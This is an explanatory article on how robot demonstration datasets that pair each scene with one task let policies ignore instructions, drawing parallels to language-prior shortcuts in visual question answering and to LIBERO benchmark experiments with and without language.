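# Scene–task correlations and sparse instruction diversity in robot demonstration datasets

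## How robots learn from labelled demonstrations, and when the instruction adds nothing

Imitation learning trains a robot from recorded examples. A person steers the robot through a chore, usually by remote control, while cameras and joint sensors record the run. A neural network then learns to produce the person's movements from the camera image. A robot that does more than one chore also needs an input to specify which one to do, and in much current work that input is a sentence such as "open the drawer". Each demonstration in the datasets used to train these robots is therefore a recorded run with an instruction attached.

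Many public datasets pair a given scene with only one or a few tasks, so the image alone often determines what the robot should do next, and the instruction just repeats it. A policy, the function that turns images and instructions into actions, can then score well while ignoring the instruction. Such a policy fails when someone asks for a different task in a familiar scene.

### What a training record contains

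Training software cuts each demonstration into many records, one for each video frame. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, write a record as a triplet (a, v, ℓ), where a is the robot's action, v the current image and ℓ the instruction. The policy π(a|v,ℓ) assigns a probability to every possible action, and training adjusts the network so as to minimise

−E[log π(a|v,ℓ)],

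the average, over all records, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to the recorded action. This number is the training loss. It is large when the policy treats what the person did as unlikely. The records are lopsided, as Xu and colleagues point out: a demonstration of 200 frames supplies 200 images and 200 actions but only one sentence.

A vision-language-action (VLA) policy is a policy of this kind built on a vision-language model, a network already trained on images and text. Some VLA policies output actions as discrete tokens, much as a language model outputs words. Others attach a separate "action expert", which starts untrained and produces continuous movements. Developers hope that the vision-language model's knowledge of words and objects will carry over to the robot. But fine-tuning on robot data can overwrite that knowledge, which is called catastrophic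 forgetting, so a policy may follow instructions badly for reasons other than redundant data. Xu and colleagues argue that the shortage of varied language makes the forgetting worse.

The scene is what the camera shows before the robot moves: the objects, layout, background and viewpoint. The task is what the robot is meant to achieve, however the request is worded, and the instruction is the sentence that makes the request. "Put the can in the bin" and "throw the can away" are two instructions for one task. *RoboFollow* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for instruction following, makes the same distinctions. It gives all paraphrases one task label and leaves goals and instructions out of its scene descriptions.

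A templated instruction fills in a fixed pattern such as "pick [object]". For a crowdsourced instruction, recruited workers, often online, write it in their own words. In hindsight annotation, someone writes the instruction after the recording to describe what the robot did. These categories overlap, since crowd workers often write in hindsight. All three affect how varied the sentences are, but the number of tasks per scene depends on what the operators recorded.

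### Measuring what the instruction adds

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. If task t occurs with probability p(t), the entropy of the task is

H(T) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t).

A task that never varies has zero entropy. Two equally common tasks give 1 bit, four give 2 bits, and each further doubling adds 1 bit. Conditional entropy, H(T|S), is the average uncertainty about the task T that remains once the scene S is known. It is the average of the entropies within each scene, weighted by each scene's share of the demonstrations. This quantity is the dataset's scene entropy, and it is zero when every scene has exactly one task.

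Mutual information measures how far knowledge of one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Its conditional form, applied to robot records, is

I(ℓ;a|v) = H(a|v) − H(a|v,ℓ).

The right-hand side takes the uncertainty about the action for someone who sees only the image and subtracts the uncertainty for someone who also has the instruction. The difference is what the instruction adds. Mutual information is symmetric, so the same quantity equals H(ℓ|v) − H(ℓ|a,v), and because the subtracted entropy cannot be negative,

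I(ℓ;a|v) ≤ H(ℓ|v).

If the image predicts the instruction, the instruction can add little information. Xu and colleagues rely on this bound. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) also rely on it in *LangForce*, and they trace the problem to how people collect robot data. An operator repeats one task in a fixed scene, so when a cabinet is in view, the instruction is almost always "open the cabinet".

The bound is loose when annotators word the same task differently. If every demonstration in a kitchen shows the same drawer being opened, and the annotators described it with sixteen equally common sentences, then H(ℓ|v) is 4 bits, even though the robot should do the same thing for all sixteen.

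Bringing in the task gives a tighter bound. Assume that the instruction affects the action only through the task: for anyone who knows the task and sees the image, the exact wording carries no further information about the action, so I(ℓ;a|T,v) = 0. The information that task and instruction jointly give about the action can be added up in either order:

I(T;a|v) + I(ℓ;a|T,v) = I(ℓ;a|v) + I(T;a|ℓ,v).

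The assumption removes the second term on the left, and the last term on the right cannot be negative. Hence

I(ℓ;a|v) ≤ I(T;a|v) ≤ H(T|v).

If every sentence also names exactly one task, the last term on the right is zero too, and the instruction is exactly as informative about the action as the task label. Paraphrases then raise H(ℓ|v) without changing how useful language is for choosing actions. The table gives the figures for a single scene at the start of a run, with all tasks and all sentences equally common.

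| What the scene's demonstrations contain | Uncertainty about the sentence | Uncertainty about the task | Highest possible success without the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task, one sentence | 0 bits | 0 bits | 100% |
| One task, sixteen sentences | 4 bits | 0 bits | 100% |
| Four tasks, one sentence each | 2 bits | 2 bits | 25% |
| Four tasks, four sentences each | 4 bits | 2 bits | 25% |

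The assumption does not always hold. An annotator who writes "lift the cup by its handle" after a run is describing the motion in that run, which narrows down the action more than the task "lift the cup" does. Defining tasks more finely can fix this. Varied wording may also help a policy handle phrasings it has not seen in training. The inequality leaves out this benefit because it concerns only the choice of action in the recorded scenes.

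The scene S also differs from the image v. Scene entropy refers to the start of a run, whereas training uses every frame. Once the gripper is moving toward the drawer, the frame shows which task is under way. The instruction therefore matters most early in a run, before the paths to the different objects diverge, and even a scene with four tasks yields many records in which the instruction is redundant.

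### Two scenes, worked through

If half of the demonstrations in a dataset come from a scene with one task and half from a scene with four equally common tasks, the scene entropy is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1 bit.

A vision-only policy, which is trained without the instruction, can reach 100% success in the single-task scene. In the four-task scene, its behaviour cannot depend on which task is requested. If it completes the four tasks with probabilities p₁ to p₄, and each run can complete only one task, these probabilities add up to at most 1. A tester who requests each task equally often will therefore see an average success rate of (p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄)/4, which is at most 25%. The policy can reach this ceiling by always completing the same task or by completing one chosen at random. If the tests mirror the data, a policy that receives no instructions can still average up to 62.5% over both scenes.

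These figures depend on the weighting. Guo and colleagues weight each scene by its share of the training demonstrations. If the operators had recorded equally many demonstrations of each of the five tasks, the four-task scene would hold four fifths of the data, the scene entropy would be 1.6 bits, and the overall ceiling, with each task tested equally often, would drop to 40%. A dataset with two equally common tasks in every scene also has an entropy of 1 bit, but its ceiling is 50%. Determining how well a vision-only policy can do therefore requires the breakdown by scene as well as the overall entropy. Guo and colleagues calculate an entropy of 0.88 bits for the simulated benchmark LIBERO and 3.78 bits for RoboFollow. Lian and colleagues found that vision-only policies did well on the parts of LIBERO with one task per scene and failed where tasks shared a scene.

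### Why redundant words are not automatically ignored

Xu and colleagues turn the first bound into a statement about training. The lowest loss that any policy can reach with both inputs is H(a|v,ℓ), and the lowest without the instruction is H(a|v). If H(ℓ|v) is at most some small number ε, then

H(a|v,ℓ) ≤ H(a|v) ≤ H(a|v,ℓ) + ε,

so dropping the language costs at most ε. In support of a small ε they note that demonstrations with different instructions rarely contain similar-looking frames. Their example is a drawer, whose presence suggests that the instruction is about opening or closing it. That still leaves up to a bit of uncertainty, unless the image also shows whether the drawer is already open. In another respect their condition is stricter than it needs to be. Under the assumption about tasks made above, a small H(T|v) is enough, so a dataset full of paraphrases gets no protection from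 them.

From the inequality Xu and colleagues go on to conclude that training ends in a vision-only policy, because such a policy is simpler. This last step is an argument from plausibility. The inequality establishes that a policy which ignores the words can come within ε of the best loss, and a policy which reads them can do at least as well. Lian and colleagues reach a similar point by Bayes' rule, writing the ideal policy as

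π(a|v,ℓ) = p(ℓ|a,v) p(a|v) / p(ℓ|v).

When the image determines the instruction, the two terms for the instruction cancel and π(a|v,ℓ) is approximately p(a|v). This holds only for pairs of image and instruction that occur in the data. If a familiar scene is paired with an instruction that never occurred there, the data do not determine the action, and two policies with identical losses may do opposite things. A high score for a vision-only policy is therefore weak evidence about whether a policy trained with language uses the instruction, because it shows only that the instruction was unnecessary. Testing whether the trained policy uses the instruction requires changing it while keeping the scene fixed.

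Training can make a policy rely more on one input than another even when the loss favours neither. Suppose there are two actions, coded +1 and −1. The image supplies a signal of +3 or −3, the instruction supplies +1 or −1, and in the training data both always have the same sign as the correct action. A linear policy multiplies the image signal by a weight w₁ and the instruction signal by a weight w₂ and adds the products. Every pair of weights with 3w₁ + w₂ = 1 fits the data perfectly, including (1/3, 0), which uses only the image, and (0, 1), which uses only the instruction. Gradient descent changes the weights in small steps that reduce the error, here a squared error. If both weights start at zero, it moves them in the ratio 3 to 1 and stops at (0.3, 0.1). If the image signal is then +3 while the instruction signal is −1, the output is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the robot takes the action the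 image indicates. If the instruction signal had been the stronger one in training, the same procedure would have produced a policy that follows the instruction.

Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, make this argument in general form for a linear model. At the start of training, each weight changes in proportion to the covariance between its input and the correct action, and scaling an input by some factor scales the change by about the same factor. They also ran a physical experiment with two bags on the table throughout. They recorded twenty demonstrations of "place tissue bag into the plate" from a left-hand camera only, and twenty of "place snack bag into the plate" from a right-hand camera only. They then fine-tuned π0, a VLA policy already trained on large robot datasets. When the instruction named one bag but the camera was in the position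 used for the other, the policy carried out the task that went with the camera position. In a setup of this design, the policy succeeded in only 20% of the swapped trials. The experiment was small, with forty demonstrations and ten trials per condition, but it put the instruction and the camera position in direct conflict, which a test of this question requires.

### Shortcut learning and the easier signal

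The general phenomenon is called shortcut learning. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on test data resembling the training data but fails when conditions change. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could have classified the pictures by shape, position or number of white pixels. It used position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the objects. A convolutional network could not have used that shortcut because its design makes it largely insensitive to position, so which rules are easy to learn depends on the learner as well as the data. The paper also gives two general reasons why networks favour simple rules.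 Stochastic gradient descent tends to find simple functions, and the most common classification loss drives little further learning once a simple predictor works.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) show in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* that networks can completely ignore a redundant signal. The researchers joined pairs of images into one, with a handwritten 0 above a car in one class and a handwritten 1 above a truck in the other. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy. Randomising the vehicle half had no effect on their outputs, while randomising the digits destroyed their performance, although one of these networks could reach 95.4% accuracy from the vehicles alone. In a separate synthetic dataset, the simple feature was right only 95% of the time and the complex ones were always right, but the networks still relied on the simple feature and made errors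 as a result.

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two properties that the word "simple" conflates: predictivity, which is how reliably a feature indicates the answer, and availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. When two features were each right 90% of the time, networks relied more on the more available one, and when its advantage in availability was large enough, they did so even if it was less predictive. In one test, a coloured circle and a coloured square each gave an imperfect indication of the answer, and the network relied more on whichever covered more of the picture. Linear models showed hardly any such bias. This does not contradict the calculation with the weights, because each feature in these data had its own errors, so there was a single best weighting for a linear model to find. Where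 two signals agree on every record, there is no single best weighting, and the weights that even a linear model learns depend on the path of training.

The number of examples of each task also matters. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, analyse linear networks trained on data in which most examples belong to clusters that share the shortcut. These networks learn the features of larger clusters sooner, and those features keep more influence on the output after training, provided that the examples within each cluster vary. If this carries over to robots, adding a few demonstrations of a second task to a scene with thousands of the first may do little to make a policy use the instruction.

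These experiments and proofs all concern classification, mostly from competing visual features, and none tests a sentence competing with a camera image. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) give a more abstract account that covers both kinds of competition. They model the learner as choosing the predictor that minimises the number of bits needed to describe it plus N times its average excess error in bits, where N is the number of training examples. They report that, on images of coloured digits, neural networks switched from one feature to another as the theory predicted.

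For a vision-only policy at its best, the excess error per record is exactly I(ℓ;a|v). Reading the instruction therefore shortens the total description once N × I(ℓ;a|v), where N is the number of records, exceeds the extra bits needed to describe a policy that reads it. If that policy takes 10,000 extra bits to describe and the instruction reduces the error by 0.01 bits per record, the threshold is a million records. If the instruction doesn't reduce the error, more demonstrations of the same kind will never make it worth reading, but recording other tasks in the same scenes raises I(ℓ;a|v). Under this theory, more data can also do harm, because with enough records even intricate background cues become worth learning if they improve prediction.

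The calculation is idealised. It treats records as independent, but successive video frames are not. As Marty and colleagues acknowledge, how hard it is to read the instruction also depends on what the learner already knows. A VLA policy starts from a model that handles language well, so the words may be easy for it to use, at least until fine-tuning weakens that ability.

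## Visual question answering: models that answered without looking at the image

In visual question answering (VQA), a program must answer a question about a photograph, such as "What color is the dog?" The models of the 2010s relied on the question and neglected the image, the reverse of what happens in robot policies. Between 2015 and 2020, researchers measured the problem, rebuilt the dataset twice, and proposed changes to the training procedure, then found that much of the apparent success of those changes came from the design of the test.

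### How far the question alone goes

*VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) introduced a dataset of about 205,000 photographs of everyday scenes. Online workers wrote three questions for each photograph, and ten other workers answered each question. To keep out questions that need no image, the researchers told the question writers to stump an imaginary "smart robot" and to ask only what a person would need the picture to answer. An answer earns full credit if at least three of the ten people gave it, two thirds if two did, and one third if one did.

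Always answering "yes" scored 29.7% on this dataset, and giving the most common answer for the question's opening words scored 37.5%. A neural network that received the question but no image reached 50.4%. Adding the image raised this to 57.8%, and nearly all of the gain came from questions whose answer was neither a number nor "yes" or "no". On "how many" questions, one model did slightly worse with the image than without it. People who answered without seeing the photograph scored 40.8%, about ten points below the question-only network, which had learned how often each answer occurs in this dataset while people relied on common sense.

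Those frequencies are very uneven. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) reports that "tennis" is the right answer to 41% of the questions that begin "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those that begin "How many". For questions that begin "Is there a clock", the answer is "yes" 98% of the time. Answering "yes" to every question that begins "Do you see a", without reading the rest of it, gives an accuracy of 87%. This is partly because workers looked at the photograph while they wrote the questions, and people rarely ask whether there is a clock tower in a picture unless they can see one.

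Goyal and colleagues point out that making all answers equally common across the dataset would not solve this, because a question's opening words would still predict its answer. A solution has to raise H(A|Q), the uncertainty about the answer once the question is known. This is the same quantity as scene entropy, H(T|S), with the question in place of the scene and the answer in place of the task.

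### Two images for each question

Goyal and colleagues therefore balanced the dataset question by question. For each photograph, they retrieved the 24 most similar ones and asked a worker to pick one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. Ten more workers then answered the question for the new photograph. The resulting dataset, VQA v2, contains about 1.1 million combinations of image and question. A model that ignores the image must give the same answer for both photographs in a pair, so it should get at least one wrong.

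The balance is incomplete. For 22% of the questions, the workers found no suitable photograph among the 24, often because the concept was rare, such as bananas that are not yellow. For about 9% of the questions, the most common new answer was the same as the old one. Even so, the entropy of the answers, averaged over question types, rose by 56%.

A question-only network scored 48.2% on the original data and 43.0% when the researchers trained and tested it on VQA v2. MCB, which had won the 2016 competition on the original dataset, scored 60.4% there. Its score fell to 54.2% on the balanced test questions and rose to 59.1% after training on the full balanced set. MCB's lead over the question-only network grew from 12 points to 16. Not all of these changes reflect greater use of the image, because the paired photographs look alike by design, which makes the visual problem harder, and the full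 balanced training set is about twice the size of the old one. When trained on a balanced set of the original size, MCB scored only 56.1%.

The pairs also test whether a model uses the image more directly than average accuracy does. After training on the original data, a network called HieCoAtt gave the same answer to both photographs in 59.9% of the pairs and answered both correctly in 13.5%. After training on the balanced data, these figures were 49.4% and 17.7%. Some of the remaining identical answers may come from failing to distinguish two similar pictures rather than from ignoring them.

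### Different answers in training and in testing

VQA v2 still had the same answer frequencies in its training and test questions, so a model that had memorised them still had an advantage. Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) split the same questions and photographs differently in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*. They grouped questions that had the same opening words and the same answer, such as every "What color is the" question with the answer "white", and put each whole group into either the training set or the test set. They chose the groups so that 99% of the words in the test questions, and nearly 96% of the test answers, also occurred in training. In the resulting dataset, VQA-CP v2 (for "changing priors"), the most common answer to "what sport" questions is "tennis" in training and "baseball" in testing.

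Every model they tried lost more than 20 points when they trained and tested it on the new division:

| Model | Accuracy on VQA v2 | Accuracy on VQA-CP v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 43.01% | 15.95% |
| SAN, which uses the question to weight regions of the image | 52.02% | 24.96% |
| NMN, which assembles a network from the structure of the question | 51.62% | 27.47% |
| MCB | 59.71% | 36.33% |

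On yes/no questions, MCB's accuracy fell from 77.9% to 41.0%, which is worse than random guessing. The network had therefore learned something that misled it, and the image did not correct the error. The test resembles Xing and colleagues' experiment with the two bags, in which the camera position pointed to one task and the instruction to the other.

The test is severe, though. When the "yes" questions of some type went into the test set and the "no" questions into the training set, almost all the training questions of that type have the answer "no". H(A|Q) for them is close to zero, so a network gains almost nothing by using the image. The collapse therefore shows what these networks do after training on such data, but not that they are unable to use an image when the data require it.

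### Repairs to the training procedure

Agrawal and colleagues also designed GVQA, a network based on SAN that recognises what is in the image separately from working out what kind of answer the question calls for. It scored 31.3% on VQA-CP v2, six points above SAN, but scored four points below SAN on VQA v2. Later researchers looked for methods that would work with any network.

Ramakrishnan, Agrawal and Lee (2018), in *Overcoming Language Priors in Visual Question Answering with Adversarial Regularization*, attached a second, small network to the part of the model that encodes the question. This adversary learns to answer from the encoded question alone. The encoder learns to make the adversary fail while keeping the full model accurate, which amounts to minimising

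L(full model) − λ L(question only),

where each L is a training loss and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If λ is too large, the encoder throws away even the information that a "What color" question needs a colour as its answer. Grand and Belinkov (2019), in *Adversarial Regularization for Visual Question Answering*, found errors of this sort, such as the answer "beach" to a question that called for an animal.

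Ramakrishnan and colleagues added a second term that rewards the model for becoming more certain of its answer once it has the image. The term estimates H(A|Q) − H(A|Q,I), where I is the image. It resembles the conditional mutual information that measures what an instruction adds for a robot, but here it measures what the image adds. Ramakrishnan and colleagues note that it isn't a proper estimate of conditional mutual information, because the two networks' probabilities need not be consistent with each other. With both terms, SAN's accuracy on VQA-CP v2 rose from 25.0% to 33.3%.

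*RUBi* (Cadene, Dancette et al., 2019) also used a question-only branch, but to change how much each training example counts. The branch produces a number between 0 and 1 for every possible answer, and training multiplies the model's scores by these numbers before computing the loss. In the paper's example, the question is "What color is the banana?" and the branch favours "yellow". If the banana in the photograph is yellow, the multiplication lowers the loss from 0.22 to 0.06, so the model learns little from it. If the banana is green, the loss rises from 0.69 to 1.20 and the model learns more. The researchers remove the branch after training.

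RUBi raised the accuracy of Cadene and colleagues' network on VQA-CP v2 from 38.5% to 47.1% but lowered it on VQA v2 from 63.1% to 61.2%. They also tried a much simpler method, sampling the training questions so that the answers within each question type were equally common. That alone raised accuracy on VQA-CP v2 to 42.1%, achieving about two fifths of RUBi's gain.

### Random guesses that beat the repairs

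Teney, Kafle and colleagues (*On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, 2020) argued that many of these gains came from how VQA-CP was built. The dataset puts each group of questions entirely in either the training set or the test set, so answers that are common for a question type in training tend to be rare in testing, and vice versa. To show the size of this effect, they wrote a program that counts the training answers for each question type and then guesses at random, with each answer's probability inversely proportional to its count. It uses only the opening words of the question, not the image. They also tested a simple remedy of their own, which pairs questions with random images during training and penalises the network for still giving the correct answer.

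| Method, tested on VQA-CP v2 | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn, a standard network, without a remedy | 42.27% | 11.93% | 46.05% |
| UpDn with both terms of Ramakrishnan and colleagues | 65.49% | 15.48% | 35.48% |
| Network of Cadene and colleagues without RUBi | 42.85% | 12.81% | 43.20% |
| The same network with RUBi | 68.65% | 20.28% | 43.18% |
| Inverted random guessing | 83.25% | 49.30% | 0.02% |
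| Random-image remedy, at its best overall setting | 83.89% | 41.60% | 44.20% |

Inverted guessing beat the published methods on yes/no and number questions, the questions on which the adversarial terms and RUBi had made their gains. On the remaining questions, RUBi had no effect, and the adversarial terms lowered UpDn's score by more than ten points.

Two common evaluation practices had hidden this. VQA-CP has no validation set, so most researchers tuned their methods on the test questions, which can lead them to exploit the inversion unintentionally. To check that a method still worked under ordinary conditions, they retrained it on VQA v2. Answers in that dataset are more evenly distributed, so inverting them lowers accuracy only slightly and the check misses the problem. Teney and colleagues instead set aside 8,000 questions from the VQA-CP training data and tested the same trained network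 on them. The random-image remedy had an overall test accuracy of 55.4%, higher than any published method in their comparison, but its accuracy on the 8,000 questions dropped from 64.7% to 54.2%. When it was retrained on VQA v2, the drop was less than three points.

Their critique does not discount all of the progress. When they trained and tested only on the "other" questions, where inverted guessing is useless, the random-image remedy still gained two points. Unshuffling, an earlier method from the same group, gained nearly five and lost less than one on familiar data. They recommended reporting results on the "other" questions alone and testing a single trained model under both familiar and changed conditions.

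A robot benchmark could have the same flaw. Suppose that each scene has one common task and one rare task in training, and that the testers request only the rare one. A policy that always avoids the common task would then pass without using the instruction. It would fail if the testers also requested the common task in the same scene.

### Agents that move

Single-input baselines also exist for tasks closer to robotics, in which a simulated agent chooses a sequence of movements. In *Shifting the Baseline*, Thomason, Gordon and Bisk (2018) trained versions of published networks for navigation and for embodied question answering, where an agent must move through a building to find the answer. In these versions, zeros replaced the image, the language or both. The navigation agents still received their previous action and a list of currently possible moves.

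In Room-to-Room, a benchmark built from images of real homes, an agent follows a written route. With one of two training methods, the agent reached the goal in 38.6% of runs with the instruction and 30.6% without it in houses it knew from training. In new houses, the rates were 21.8% with the instruction and 13.3% without it, while a simple rule (pick a random direction, then walk forward up to five steps) reached the goal in 16.3% of runs. The agent without instructions had apparently learned where routes in the familiar houses tend to lead. A vision-only robot policy has the same advantage in a scene that is always paired with the same task.

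The other training method kept the agent on the correct route at every step. With this method, the agent given the instruction but no image succeeded more often in new houses than the full agent (22.1% against 19.6%), so which input goes unused also depends on the training method. An agent given neither input still succeeded in 17.1% of these runs, because actions follow one another in predictable ways. For example, an agent that has just turned right seldom turns left next.

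In another test, the agent had to approach a fridge, a garbage can or a microwave. In familiar rooms, it succeeded in 77.7% of runs with the command and 35.6% without it. If the three requests are equally common, an agent without the command can succeed at most a third of the time on average, so 35.6% is about what one would expect from an agent that can reach an object but doesn't know which one to choose.

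The choice of questions in a dataset strongly affects how well a model can score without seeing the image. On the question-answering part of EQA, a benchmark whose builders filtered out easy questions, a language-only model scored 48.8% and the full model 64.0%. On IQUAD, whose builders randomised the arrangement of objects, the language-only model did no better than always giving the most common answer, at 41.7%, while the full model reached 88.3%. Thomason and colleagues recommend that every new dataset include results for models with each input removed in turn.

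### Vision-language models in 2026

Today's vision-language models learn from far broader material than the VQA training set, but they can still often answer benchmark questions without the image, for different reasons. *MMGist* (2026) gave five models only the text of questions from existing benchmarks. Text-only accuracy was 66.7% on AI2D, which asks about diagrams. The paper explains that some questions or answer options are worded so that only one answer is plausible, and that general knowledge can make the image unnecessary. *DatBench* (2026) ran 27 models without images and removed the questions they could solve, with a higher threshold for removing multiple-choice questions because they are easier to guess.

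The problem varies a great deal between benchmarks. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), one model scored 100% without images on a multiple-choice test about volumes that had a fixed layout. On other tasks in the same study, removing the images lowered scores by up to 60 points. An unchanged score can also mean that the model fails with or without the images, as on one task where all three models scored zero in both conditions. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) reports that a model without the image solved only 4 of 522 tasks on all three attempts. It solved 67 at least once, mostly by lucky guesses between two options.

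As with a vision-only policy, a high score without the image doesn't show that a model ignores the image when it has one. In *Seeing without Looking* (2026), the model LLaVA scored 94% on 300 questions with two possible answers. It still scored 88% with part of the image blacked out, but without the image it gave the negative answer every time and scored 50%. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), a Polish benchmark, also tested models with the image and any answer options but no question, which is the closest test to a vision-only robot policy.

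### The comparison with robot policies

The robot problem is the VQA problem with the two inputs exchanged.

| | Visual question answering | Robot policy |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected input | Photograph | Instruction |
| Input behind the shortcut | Question | Camera image |
| Model that measures the shortcut | Question-only model | Vision-only policy |
| Balanced pair | One question, two images, two answers | One scene, two instructions, two different actions |
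| Variety that doesn't help by itself | More photographs that have the same answer | More sentences that name the same task |

The last row is relevant to the difference between varied wording and varied tasks. The original VQA dataset had more than 200,000 different photographs, but models still neglected them because the answer to a given type of question changed too little from one photograph to the next. Paraphrasing a robot's instructions adds the same kind of variety, since it changes the wording without changing the task. Robot researchers have since adopted counterparts to both kinds of repair, using training objectives that penalise a vision-only policy and scenes that allow several instructions.

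A VQA model answers once, whereas a robot acts repeatedly, and its later images show which task is under way. Suppose that a scene has two equally common tasks and that the difference becomes visible after 40 of 200 frames. Uncertainty about the task is 1 bit for the first 40 frames and zero for the other 160, so the instruction can add at most 0.2 bits per frame on average. In a perfectly balanced VQA dataset, by contrast, every record would require the image. A robot that starts on the wrong task also produces images that match that task, so an early error can persist.

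Adding a second task to a robot scene also usually takes more work than adding a second image to a VQA question. Goyal and colleagues added about 479,000 images to their dataset without taking new photographs. For each one, workers only had to choose among 24 existing pictures and supply ten short answers. A second instruction for a robot scene is just as easy to write, but imitation learning also needs matching actions, and recording those normally requires someone to put the objects back and steer the robot through the other task. However, an operator with a drawer and a cup on the table can record a demonstration with either, whereas the VQA workers found no suitable picture for more than a fifth of the questions.

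## LIBERO: the same benchmark with one task per scene and with ten

LIBERO is a collection of simulated tabletop tasks for a single robot arm. It was released in 2023 to study how robots transfer knowledge from one task to the next, and has since become a standard test for VLA policies. In one of its four parts, ten tasks share a single scene, while in the other three almost every task has its own scene. All four parts use the same simulator, robot and style of instruction, so comparing them is close to a controlled experiment on the number of tasks per scene.

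### Four suites of ten tasks

The benchmark has four parts, called suites. The table draws on descriptions by Lian and colleagues and by Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) in *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations*.

| Suite | What the robot does | Tasks per scene |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Moves a black bowl to a plate, from a different starting place in each task | Nearly always one |
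| Object | Puts a named item in a basket | One |
| Long | Completes several steps, in most cases two goals in a row | Nearly always one |
| Goal | Does one of ten different things, such as opening a drawer, turning on a stove or putting a wine bottle on a cabinet | Ten |

The suites differ in how closely scene and task are coupled, but instruction wording varies little in any of them. Many Goal instructions follow the pattern "put the [object] in/on the [receptacle]", and Chen, Yang and colleagues describe the instructions as short and drawn from a closed set.

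If the ten Goal tasks are equally common, the suite's scene entropy is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, and a vision-only policy can succeed in at most 10% of trials. If every scene in the other suites has exactly one task, their scene entropy is zero and the ceiling is 100%. If each suite also has the same number of demonstrations, the whole benchmark would have an entropy of 0.83 bits, close to the 0.88 bits that Guo and colleagues calculated, and a vision-only policy could succeed in at most 77.5% of trials overall.

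The suites also differ in ways unrelated to the instruction. Long tasks take more steps, and Goal tasks require a wider range of movements. Comparison with a policy that receives the instruction controls for this, because if Goal were simply harder, that policy would do badly on it too. The test scenes closely resemble the training scenes, so a policy loses nothing by recognising a scene and repeating what the robot did there.

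### Training without the instruction

Lian and colleagues ran this comparison with a policy that joins Qwen3-VL-4B, a vision-language model, to a separate network that generates the robot's movements. They trained one version on images and instructions and another on images alone. They trained each version on all four suites together, then tested it in 500 trials per suite.

| Suite | Success with the instruction | Success without it | Difference in points |
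|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% | −7.6 |
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% | +0.8 |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% | −6.0 |
| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% | −87.6 |
| All four | 96.5% | 71.4% | −25.1 |

The Goal result almost exactly matches the 10% ceiling. The difference on Object is four trials out of 500, which is too small to be meaningful.

The policy that received the instruction must have used it on the Goal suite, because no policy could reach 97.4% there without it. On the other suites, the images were enough to identify the task, so a high score is not evidence that a policy follows instructions.

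The average over all four suites is hard to interpret for the same reason, and two policies with similar averages can have opposite weaknesses. OpenVLA, an earlier VLA policy that does receive instructions, averages 76.5% in the comparison by Lian and colleagues, only five points above the version that received none. Yet OpenVLA scored 79.2% on Goal, so it clearly used the instructions, and its average is low mainly because it scored only 53.7% on Long.

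Lian and colleagues also tried to measure H(ℓ|v), the uncertainty about the instruction given the image, directly on Goal. They tested how well the trained policy's language model could predict the correct sentence from the image. Its average error was 8.51 nats per token, where a nat is about 1.44 bits and a token is a word or part of one. They interpret this as overconfidence because their own method produced a higher figure. But a model that gave the ten sentences equal probability would have a total error of only 2.3 nats for a whole sentence, far less than this model's average for one token. The measurement mostly reflects how badly the model had come to predict text, which fits their observation that robot training left it unable to hold a coherent conversation.

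### The same result from a much smaller policy

Chen, Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with CoRP, a policy with fewer than 50 million parameters and no pretrained vision-language model. It combines a small image encoder with a small text encoder. For the version without language, they replaced the text encoder with a learned constant. Success fell from 95.8% to 9.2% on Goal and by at most 11.2 points on the other suites. The two policies have so little in common that the drop on Goal must come from the structure of the data.

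This experiment also gives a reason for the collapse. During training, a small classifier learned to identify the current task from the policy's visual features. Without language, its accuracy on the first frame of a Goal trial was 8.6%, about chance for ten tasks, and in every suite this accuracy closely tracked the success rate. The policy had apparently learned to perform the tasks but couldn't tell which one to do. Chen, Yang and colleagues describe its behaviour as committing to a random goal.

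The classifier also helps explain the smaller losses on Spatial and Long. When the researchers plotted the visual features of the version without language, the Object tasks formed separate clusters, the Goal tasks merged into one cluster, and a few tasks overlapped in both Spatial and Long. Some scenes in these last two suites evidently look so alike that the image doesn't fully determine the task, and "one task per scene" is only an approximation for them.

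With ten tasks in one scene, a network needs the instruction, but it may still use it poorly. CoRP normally compresses each camera image into 48 tokens, and the instruction influences which visual details they carry. A variant that kept all 256 image tokens had a success rate of only 55.8% on Goal, against at least 87.6% on each of the other suites. When Chen, Yang and colleagues swapped the instruction and held the image fixed, the visual features that fed the action generator changed by 49.7% in the standard version and by 5.4% in the variant, although both had trained on the same ten tasks in the same scene.

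### RoboTwin 2.0 and RoboCasa: scenes that give the task away

On RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark of 50 two-arm tasks, CoRP did slightly better without language. Its success rate rose from 75.8% to 78.5% in tidy scenes and from 73.4% to 76.1% in scenes with random clutter, textures and lighting. The classifier identified the task from the first frame with over 99.9% accuracy in both settings, so the instruction added almost no information. Randomizing the scenes didn't change this because it alters how a scene looks without making a second task plausible in it.

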